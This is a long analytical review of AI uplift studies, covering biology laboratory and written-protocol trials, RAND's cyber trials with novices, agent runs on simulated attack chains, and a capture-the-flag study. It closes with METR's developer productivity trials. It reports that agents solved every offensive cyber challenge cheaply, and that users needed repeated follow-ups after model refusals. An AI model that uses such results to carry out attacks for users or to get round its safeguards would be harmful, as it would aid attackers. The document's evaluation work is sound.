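The risk difference supports a firmer conclusion. For the core sequence, its 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, well below the 15-point gain that experts and forecasters had predicted on average. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners with this amount of training a gain that large within eight weeks. The interval does include a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the control arm's success rate.

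### Written protocols and newer models

AI appears to help beginners more with writing than with laboratory work. In a separate AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't give the success rates alongside the odds ratio, but if 20% of the control group had succeeded, 54% of the assisted group would have, a risk ratio of 2.7.

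This effect is much clearer than any that Hong and colleagues found, although the studies differed in their tasks and participants, and possibly in their models. Part of the gap is probably because a model can write most of a document for a beginner but can't handle the cells for them. Someone new to AI may also get most of the benefit on a writing task from a single good request, whereas laboratory work requires them to repeatedly notice a problem, describe it and act on the advice.

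As of early October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with a model released in 2026. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, and METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but METR says most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. A repeat with newer models and the same four-hour course would show whether the models had become more useful to beginners. To measure how much a practised user would gain, researchers would also need to randomly assign some participants to weeks of training.

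## Cyber trials with lower-skilled participants

Cyber trials might find more uplift than laboratory trials, because a model can write most of what a hacker has to type but can't handle cells for a beginner. AISI commissioned RAND to measure uplift among people who are not expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized trial, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

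The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete simulated attack. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to RAND's follow-up to the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). RAND grouped participants by technical skill, so its novices were domain novices who may or may not have been good with chatbots.

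RAND found that AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background.

### Why the harder chains showed so little

Participants must pass every stage of a chain to complete it, so moderate difficulty at each stage leads to a very low completion rate. If a chain had six stages and unassisted participants had a 60% chance of passing each one, only 4.7% would finish (0.6⁶). If AI raised the chance at each stage to 70%, 11.8% would finish.

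In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, an effect that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than a boost at every stage.

Help of that kind can be large and still barely change the number of people who finish. If AI raises the chance of passing the first stage of the invented six-stage chain from 60% to 90% but doesn't help with later stages, the completion rate rises only from 4.7% to 7%. For 80% power, a trial would need about 32 people in each arm to detect the first-stage gain, but about 1,600 to detect the gain in completed chains.

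This is another floor effect, and it makes any ratio between the arms almost meaningless because one lucky participant can change it completely.

If none of 78 assisted participants completed a chain, the true completion rate with AI, and therefore the absolute gain, would probably be below 4%. So a trial with a floor effect can still show that few such people could carry out the whole attack with those chatbots in that much time. But the floor effect leaves open how close they came, and whether another day or a better tool would have let many of them finish.

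The motivational part of onboarding uplift makes trial participants harder to compare with real attackers. A volunteer who would otherwise have given up may persist because a chatbot suggests something to try next. Someone already determined to break into a system needs less encouragement, so the trial could overstate how much AI would help them. But AI could also encourage people who would never otherwise have attempted an attack. Aguirre and colleagues address this possibility in their first recommendation to AI developers, which is to avoid enabling new would-be attackers.

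### Did novices gain more than technical participants?

Aguirre and colleagues say the larger estimates for novices may indicate "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most, but they describe the evidence as limited. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each skill group had 39 people in each arm, and AI raised completion from 20% to 38% among novices and from 90% to 95% among technical participants. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +38 points for the novices' gain, and from about −10 to +36 points for the difference between the two groups' gains.

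A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. In the same invented example, 90% of technical participants succeed without help, so they could gain at most ten percentage points. AI would multiply the odds of success by nearly the same factor for both groups, 2.5 for novices and 2.1 for technical participants. Whether AI narrows the skill gap can therefore depend on the measure and on how easy the challenge is.

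Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was significant. Comparing only finishers can also be misleading, because the deadline removes the slowest people from both arms.

For example, suppose participants have eight hours, and AI triples the rate at which they finish from 0.05 to 0.15 per hour. The share who finish would rise from 33% to 70%, but the average time among finishers would fall only from 3.7 hours to 3.2, which would look like a speed-up of 16%. RAND's figure of 2.2 could understate the help novices received, or it could be due to chance.

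Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those people (roughly 16, or about a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The uplift estimate should include this lost time if the model will keep its safeguards, because a real attacker would lose time too, but the estimate will be too low for a model without safeguards.

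In commercial data from a much larger event, the advantage of AI teams over human-only teams was also largest among lower-ranked teams. Hack The Box, which runs a hacking platform, held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Some teams registered as AI teams, which used agents with human oversight, and others as human-only. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the 120 active AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the 958 active human-only teams.

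Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams chose their own side instead of being randomly assigned, and the size of the event doesn't correct for that. A team able to set up an agent for a competition probably has more technical skill than a casual human entrant, especially near the bottom of the rankings. The company also presents the results as guidance for firms on where to deploy AI and how to invest in staff, a subject in which it has a commercial interest.

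### Meta's study of Llama 3

Meta also found no significant uplift in a 2024 study with a much less capable model. It ran the study as part of CyberSecEval 3, its set of security tests, and summarized it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The participants were 62 volunteers from within the company, 31 with offensive security experience and 31 without.

Participants first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant improvement for experts or novices.

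Comparing participants with themselves removes differences in talent between the arms, which had caused problems in RAND's early biology study. But because everyone used the model second, its effect is mixed with other differences between the stages. Participants may have learned something about hacking in the first stage, which would make the model look better than it was. They may also have been tired by the second stage or found its challenge harder, which would make the model look worse. Meta could have separated these effects from the model's by giving half of the participants the model first.

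Participants practiced hacking in the first stage but did not practice using Llama, so any time they later spent learning the tool reduced its measured benefit. With 31 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement only if it was at least about half the standard deviation of individual changes. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit for either group, but it shows no sign of a large one.

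### Agents on RAND's challenges

RAND's follow-up had a very different result from its human trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models ran in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer and act on the results. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

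The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding. Anyone able to install the program could now easily solve challenges that had defeated nearly all of the human participants, including technically trained ones who had a chatbot and eight hours.

RAND published the human trial, which found that chatbots had given little measurable uplift, on 28 May 2026. According to the follow-up, publicly available agents could already complete all of the same challenges in April. The trial was still accurate about the chatbots of 2025, but it was badly out of date as a guide to what novices could do when it was published.

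The follow-up also has weaknesses. On at least one occasion, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system, so its result did not come from an independent attempt. Sperisen and colleagues also ran the agents themselves, so their claim that unskilled users could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the prompts contained. They acknowledge that some non-technical people would find installing and running Claude Code daunting.

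The targets were also passive, whereas a real organisation may detect an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders. The comparison with the human participants is fair in this respect, since both faced the same passive systems, but solving the challenges doesn't show that an agent could successfully attack a defended company.

### Three changes at once

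Three things changed between RAND's trial and its follow-up: the models were newer, they worked as agents instead of answering in a chat window, and there was no longer a participant deciding what to ask. RAND made all three changes at once, so its results can't show how much each one contributed, or whether the trial's participants had failed to use most of what their chatbots could offer.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons from a 24-hour university capture-the-flag competition, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text called flags. The 17 challenges were new, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude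 Haiku 3.5. During the competition, the researchers also ran four autonomous agents, using the same models, on the same challenges.

The best agent, a commercial one using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time and would have come second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 and would have tied for third. A large gap between people and agents can therefore appear without a newer model.

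Opus 4.1 is the most useful model for interpreting RAND's trial because RAND's participants also had access to it. With the commercial agent, it solved 10 of the 17 challenges and would have placed fifth among the human teams. This suggests that the chatbots RAND's participants used were more capable than the trial's results showed. However, Tang and colleagues used different challenges from RAND's, so their result doesn't show that Opus 4.1 could have completed the harder attack chains by itself.

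The users were only part of the reason. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved with each model, without any human user involved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the total ranged from 3 to 12 depending on the agent. The two better agents could install tools and work directly in a terminal, while the other two had fixed or specially adapted tools that sometimes didn't suit the challenge. With Claude Code, the total ranged from 3 to 11 depending on the model. Changing only the tools or only the model could therefore change the total about fourfold, even though no one's prompting skill was involved.

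These scores somewhat overstate the agents' abilities. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, and the Claude Code results come from the best of six versions of the prompt. The human scoreboard also included competitors outside the study, who may have used other AI tools or none.

Newer models also did better on tests with no human user. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Performance rose steadily each time UK AISI multiplied the computing budget, and showed no sign of levelling off. In a later post, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks.

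Replacing a chat assistant with an agent changes the user's job as well as the model's tools. Tang and colleagues found that people using the chat assistant took a median of 23 seconds to run a suggested command and paste back the output, and rejected less than 1% of suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent runs the commands and reads the output itself, faster and without getting tired.

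People helped when they contributed knowledge. The developers of the commercial agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional guidance. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 points and put it ahead of every human team. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display it didn't have, and a person with relevant experience then redirected it. The developers knew which challenges had failed and had a second chance at them, so part of the improvement comes from extra attempts, but removing the human is clearly not an advantage in itself.

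Tang and colleagues conclude that players' prompting, rather than the models' reasoning, often limited them. The results show only that some players got less from the models than they could have, because the comparison with agents also changed the tools, and agents with poor tools solved very little. In RAND's case, even a perfect chatbot user would have had older models and needed to carry out the steps by hand. Users' mistakes probably account for some of the gap between its two studies, but neither study shows that they account for most of it. To find out, RAND could run the 2025 models as agents on its own challenges and give the 2026 agents to a new group of novices.

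### How experienced users prompted

The conversations that Tang and colleagues recorded show how players inexperienced with AI used it. Before the competition, most players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but once it began, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Of the prompts the researchers graded, 38% gave the model little or no information, context or guidance on what was needed.

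Players who reported more AI expertise used recognised prompting strategies more often than those who reported little (66% against 23%). They also succeeded at 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for the less experienced group. The most common strategy was to work through a problem with the model in several logical steps. The best players also told it what they had noticed, which ideas they suspected were right and what had happened when they ran a command.

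Errors affected 42% of responses to people with little or no AI expertise, compared with 17% of responses to experts. The inexperienced users' conversations also contained 91% of the refusals, although there were only 19 refusals in total. If the same was true in RAND's trial, refusals there may have most affected the people who knew least about using AI.

Some weaker players repeatedly gave the model the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. They added no new information, and the model's earlier failed attempts remained in its context. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine. Agents could get stuck in much the same way, rewording a failed solution until they ran out of time.

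The difference between 62% and 27% almost certainly exaggerates the effect of prompting skill. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, which partly reflects the ability that the competition tested. Players also chose their own tasks, and one researcher classified all the conversations, though their repeat coding of 50 logs was fairly consistent.

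A better test would look at players who were good with AI but knew little about security. Tang and colleagues report that 64% of this group achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise solved one challenge or none. But these percentages don't fit the paper's other figures, which imply that the first group had only three people, and a group of three can't produce a figure of 64%. The pattern is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to use.

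One player shows how someone new to a subject could benefit from an AI assistant without knowing good prompts in advance. The player, who reported no experience in any of the competition's subjects, kept asking the assistant to explain things and used the explanations to give it new tasks. They finished with the second-highest score among players with no experience, but said afterward that their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

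Players' opinions were a poor guide to the source of the problem. Their trust in the assistant fell during the competition, and they blamed flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that didn't work. Yet the same models outscored most of the human teams when working as agents. Hong and colleagues had attributed a similar loss of confidence in their laboratory trial to the limits of the models. The competition shows that people can lose confidence in a model that is capable of much more than they get from it, though an agent can't take over hands-on laboratory work as it can take over work on a computer.

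Weaker players didn't get better at using the assistant with more time. Early in the competition, they tended to ask specific questions, such as which command would produce a particular output. Later, they were more likely to ask what to try next, leaving the strategy to the assistant. Higher-scoring teams handed over whole challenges at first, then began dividing the difficult ones into smaller tasks. The weaker players may have been tired, or may have reached challenges they didn't understand well enough to ask about. Their only training in the assistant was a two-minute video, and some of the least experienced ignored its advice to start a new conversation for each challenge.

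## People using a model compared with the model alone

RAND's agents outperformed people using chatbots, but the agents also had newer models and better tools. A better-controlled test compares the same model's scores on the same questions with and without a human user. If the model scores higher alone, its users didn't get everything they could have from it, and the difference in scores is a rough measure of this under-elicitation.

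Suppose people with only the internet score 20% on a set of written questions (C), people with a model score 50% (A), and the model alone scores 80% (M). The measured uplift would be 30 percentage points. If the assisted participants had pasted every question into the model and submitted its answers, the uplift would have been 60 points. They therefore achieved half of the gain they could have had by copying the model's answers, calculated as (A − C) / (M − C).

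The comparison takes little work because researchers can run the model overnight and don't have to train anybody. But it is fair only if participants could have given the model the whole question. Whoever wrote a benchmark question has already decided which facts matter and stated them clearly. A beginner with a failed experiment has to do that before a model can help, so a model's score on benchmark questions may overstate how much copying and pasting would help the beginner.

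### A trial with 57 biology novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues made this comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They tested 57 biology novices in two cohorts. The first was the ten people mentioned earlier, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or sociology. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI models and only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

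The tasks came from eight question sets. Participants had 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions, four to six hours for questions from two harder sets, five hours for coding tasks and 13 hours for a virology design task. In the assisted condition, they could consult several models and compare the answers. The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

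Some of these biology novices had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe their participants as ranging from students to expert red-teamers. The main results pool all of them, so the study can't show how much earlier practice with AI helped. Its average user was probably more skilled with AI than the average member of the public.

The paper's abstract states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points. The effect is still large, and far clearer than anything in the laboratory trials.

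Assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On one set of virology questions, assisted novices scored 0.277, experts 0.222, and novices with only the internet 0.051. But novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had 15 to 30, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

### Where users fell short of the model

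The table compares assisted novices with models working alone on four of the sets. A perfect score is 1.

| Question set | Questions used | Assisted novices | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 0.278 | 0.211 (best), 0.107 (average) |

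The gap between assisted novices and the model alone is clearest in molecular biology, where the novices got about half the best model's score. Each question went to two participants. If one of the two had AI, the assisted score comes from 40 answers, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 0.41. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the upper end would be roughly 0.6, which is close to the model's score, so that gap is less certain. The true intervals are probably wider, because the same ten people gave all the answers.

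The best model is also a demanding standard, because researchers identify it after marking the answers, whereas participants had to choose without knowing which model would do best. Picking the top scorer afterward also means its score is probably raised by luck. If five equally good models each had a 45% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, the top scorer would get about 54% on average. Luck of that size could account for a good part of a 24-point gap, but not all of it.

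On the pathogen questions, assisted novices did about as well as if they had picked a model at random and copied its answers. They may still have scored lower than the best model alone, which must have done at least as well as the average one. A user who knew which model to trust could have matched its score by copying its answers.

People clearly outscored even the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model adds most on less structured questions. The evidence for this is thin. A score of 0.278 is what five correct answers out of 18 would give, and the confidence interval around such a result runs from about 0.10 to 0.53. A few participants also found questions from this set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early. Searching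 the web may have helped these participants independently of AI.

### Why people lost correct answers

Participants in this study could give the model the full question, so trouble describing the problem can't account for much of the loss. They were more likely to have received a good answer and then failed to use it. According to an analysis of their notes, 80.5% of assisted participants asked a model directly for an answer at least once, 83.1% tried to verify what a model had told them, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. (These percentages imply a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.)

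Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who barely understands the sources may reject a correct answer after checking it, even though checking is normally sensible. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a virology question and went to outside sources to settle it. An expert could do that quickly, but a novice might find a third answer and not know which to trust.

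If too much second-guessing caused most of the loss, participants might recover it without months of practice. Researchers could tell participants to submit the model's answer unless they had a strong reason to change it. On multiple-choice questions, that instruction alone might bring novices close to the model's score. It would be less useful on a real project, where nobody has written out the options and a wrong answer can waste weeks.

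Low motivation may also have contributed, since most people answering the written questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Refusals are a less likely cause. In 89.6% of cases, the notes contained no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than the abstract's phrase "reported little difficulty" implies, because people may have encountered refusals without mentioning them.

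Having a model also did not make people reliable judges of their own work. When assisted participants said they were 100% confident, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident people without AI. A benchmark gives full credit for each correct answer, but an attacker would also have to act on the wrong answers that seemed just as certain.

Comparing people using a model with the model alone therefore measures how much performance is lost, but doesn't identify the cause. Inexperience with AI may be the cause, but this study included people with relevant experience and doesn't show that they lost less.

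### What changed with more time

Participants submitted their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes. On most question sets, assisted participants' scores rose as they kept working, while the control group's stayed largely flat. Scale AI, which led the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, writes in its summary that the advantage often grew with time spent on a task.

Uplift on most of these sets would therefore have been smaller in a shorter session. This matters for trials made up of small tasks, such as OpenAI's 2024 study, where each task took 20 to 30 minutes. Because the control scores barely changed, extra time would have raised both the difference and the ratio between the arms' scores. In the cell-culture task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, the control arm steadily caught up. Over a few hours, at least, the models seemed to help novices answer questions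 they would not have managed alone. A person with only the internet might still learn to answer them after weeks of studying biology.

The half-hourly scores should be read with some caution. Participants could stop once they had made no real progress since their previous guess. If the later averages include only people who were still working, they reflect a different mix of people and questions from the early averages. Having to submit a new guess every half-hour may also have prompted people to reconsider answers they would otherwise have kept.

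The rise in scores is evidence that more time on a task helps, but it doesn't show that participants became more skilled with the tool. Time was counted separately for each question, so someone's guess after 90 minutes was better than their guess after 30 because they had spent another hour on the same problem. A practised user could show the same pattern. If people were getting better at using AI, their fortieth question should have gone better than their first after the same number of minutes. The published charts don't show this comparison because they plot scores against minutes on a task rather than weeks in the study.

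The ten people who worked for two months are not ideal for such an analysis, because an improvement over that time could have had several causes. They were also learning biology, and because they alternated between conditions, they could use what a model had taught them on their next question without AI. A new model arrived partway through as well.

Longer conversations with a model don't necessarily lead to better answers either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, reanalysed 399 conversations from a 2022 experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and ten extra turns with roughly half the odds. The length of the conversations probably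 didn't cause most of the errors, since people keep asking when a question is hard.

### The task where AI didn't help

The 13-hour limit in the study's abstract applied to the virology design task, the only set on which AI made no significant difference. The control group scored 0.582 and the assisted group 0.534, and assisted scores fell slightly over time. The study's evidence that long sessions help comes from questions lasting between 90 minutes and six hours.

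Zhang and colleagues think the result reflects their decision to give everyone the key scientific paper at the start, with two hours to study it. If a model would have helped mainly by finding and summarising that paper, supplying it to both groups would remove most of the advantage.

This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with one control participant's comment that the task was more manageable without a model than tasks that required finding information. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and it explains the closing of the gap better than the scores on individual parts, where the control group did better on three of the six and the assisted group did better on one. With only about 15 participants in total, chance could easily produce that pattern. The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions, so they had to score the last part on seven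 criteria instead of ten. To test their explanation, they would have to give the paper to some participants and withhold it from others.

According to Scale AI's summary, the gaps between the assisted and control groups were largest on longer, more complex tasks. One coding task with a five-hour limit fits this pattern: the assisted group scored 0.778 and the control group scored 0.167. The longest task doesn't fit it, and neither does another five-hour coding task, on which both groups scored zero. The tasks' requirements seem to have mattered more than their length.

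### Larger studies of the public

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a much larger randomized trial, in which members of the public used language models to assess medical symptoms. It had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom, according to the news site The Decoder. The trial used ten realistic scenarios, and participants had to identify a possible cause of the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to seeking emergency care. Some had a language model, while others searched for information using any method they chose.

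The models perform about as well as doctors on medical exams, according to The Decoder, but were far less effective when these participants used them. Exam scores are only a rough guide to the size of this drop, because an exam question lists the relevant symptoms, while a person talking to a chatbot has to decide which ones to mention. A beginner in a laboratory is more like that person than like someone given Zhang and colleagues' ready-made questions.

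It is harder to say whether the user or the model is responsible for the loss. The Decoder's report treats the user as the bottleneck, while the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the loss to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. Both accounts can be right, because a model's answer depends on what the user types. A person may leave out an important symptom, and the model may fail to ask about it. If developers train models to ask better follow-up questions, unskilled users will gain more without any practice. A trial with today's model could then understate the uplift its successor would give equally inexperienced users.

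*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much less accurate people using a chatbot were than the chatbot alone on the same questions. The main study recruited 650 online workers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could talk to the chatbot however they liked. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user.

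On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did not do significantly worse than Llama alone. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to two effects. Users phrased questions more ambiguously than the benchmark did, which lowered scores, but they also sometimes caught the model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

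The gap between the two models was much smaller when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when the models worked alone. The difference was nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and only five when they first tried each question themselves. If the two models had been successive releases from one developer, a trial with these users would have shown a small improvement even though the newer model was much better on its own. Developers who compare uplift results from one model to the next could therefore miss rapid progress.

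Researchers can't correct for the loss by subtracting a standard amount from a model's score. Across individual questions, the accuracy of the model working alone had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of its users. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if the users' answers had followed the same distribution as the model's. The model's accuracy correlated even more weakly, at about 0.26, with how much users improved on a question.

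### Why the model's score isn't an upper bound

A skilled user can score higher than the model alone by accepting its good answers and using knowledge it lacks to correct its bad ones. The model's score is therefore not an upper limit on what people can achieve with it. In the cyber competition that Tang and colleagues studied, occasional guidance from experienced people helped an agent solve two challenges it had failed alone.

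Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much ordinary people could add to a model's accuracy. More than 420 participants and the model GPT-5-mini separately answered questions, including ones on science, long documents and spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, a majority vote of the participants was correct 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9% of the time. The researchers then chose between the human and AI answers using a rule based on how confident each side was. This combination was correct 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

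The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 77.8%. The rule missed nearly all of this possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also let participants see the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model had got wrong, participants improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

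A model's score on its own may be a reasonable estimate of what novices could score on written questions if they used the model well. It's more likely to underestimate what experts could score, since they have more knowledge to add and can recognise more errors. But in Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists using the model made slightly more critical errors than the model did alone.

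The model's score also depends on how researchers test it. Chang and colleagues found that when a model had to reply with a single letter, a common benchmark format, its scores differed from its users' scores by an average of 21 points. When it could reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points. One public leaderboard that used the single-letter format gave GPT-4o 48% on high-school mathematics, although the model did quite well on such questions when it could write out its reasoning.

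Refusals can also distort the score. On Zhang and colleagues' virology design task, assisted novices outscored the average model. But two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero, so the novices' lead is weak evidence that they added anything to what the models could do alone.

If a model working alone outscores the people using it on the same questions, that is good evidence that the users didn't get all the help the model could give. Users who match or beat the model may still have under-elicited it, because the researchers may have under-elicited it too when testing it alone, or because more skilled users would have scored even higher.

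### When there is no model-only score

Hong and colleagues could not compare their participants' laboratory results with a model-only score, because a chatbot can't do the physical work by itself. Researchers can ask a model written questions about the same techniques, but large gains on such questions have not so far carried over into comparable gains in the laboratory.

The missing score makes the low completion rate in their trial harder to interpret. Participants may have failed to get good advice from the models, received good advice but been unable to follow it, or received bad advice. On a multiple-choice test, the model's own answers would help to separate these possibilities. In a laboratory, researchers would need another group, in which an experienced AI user questions the model while a beginner does the work by hand. They could compare these pairs with beginners who do both. If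 the pairs did much better, and the experienced users knew no more biology than the beginners, poor elicitation would be a likely cause of the low completion rate.

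## Experiments on training and practice with AI tools

None of the uplift trials described so far randomly assigned participants to different amounts of training with AI. Hong and colleagues, for instance, gave both arms the same four-hour course. Researchers studying programming, office work and education have randomly assigned training in this way, and METR has tracked how software developers' results changed as they spent more hours with a tool.

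### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each. Developers listed the tasks they wanted to do, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

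METR found that the average time per task was 19% longer when developers could use AI than when they could not, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for how long developers had expected each task to take, because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to look slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People who can't tell that a tool is slowing them down will find it hard to learn when to stop using it, so practice alone may not fix the problem.

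### Did inexperience cause the slowdown?

Lack of practice is a plausible explanation. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, only 44% had used Cursor. Anyone still learning it would lose time only on the tasks with AI. In the paper's chart of results by experience, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI. Perhaps Cursor takes more than 50 hours to master, and the trial mostly measured people with less practice than that.

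METR lists below-average use of AI tools among ten possible causes whose effect is unclear, and gives several reasons to doubt that it explains much of the slowdown. Before the trial, METR trained the developers and checked that they could prompt Cursor to edit their own code. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did barely changed the result. METR also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had used Cursor by then, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

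The apparent speedup among developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience disappeared after publication, when a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks would change the group's result from a 25% speedup to roughly zero, according to a footnote since added to the paper. That is still better than a 19% slowdown, but the group consists of only two people.

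METR's analyses are good evidence against a learning delay of a few hours, but much weaker evidence about longer delays. Developers completed an average of 8.5 tasks with AI, or about 17 hours of work, so excluding the first eight leaves only the later tasks of developers who did more than eight. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to draw strong conclusions about experience, and note that heavy users may get worse at working without AI. This would increase those users' measured speedup even if they had become no faster with AI.

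METR also judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as its own researchers did. That makes them reasonable stand-ins for ordinary users, but their results don't show how much a very skilled user could have gained. The paper mentions methods the developers didn't typically use, such as having the model generate many solutions and select the best.

Other explanations for the slowdown have more support. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. By contrast, one developer who was using a programming feature for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects domain novices, for whom almost everything is unfamiliar.

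### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
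| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
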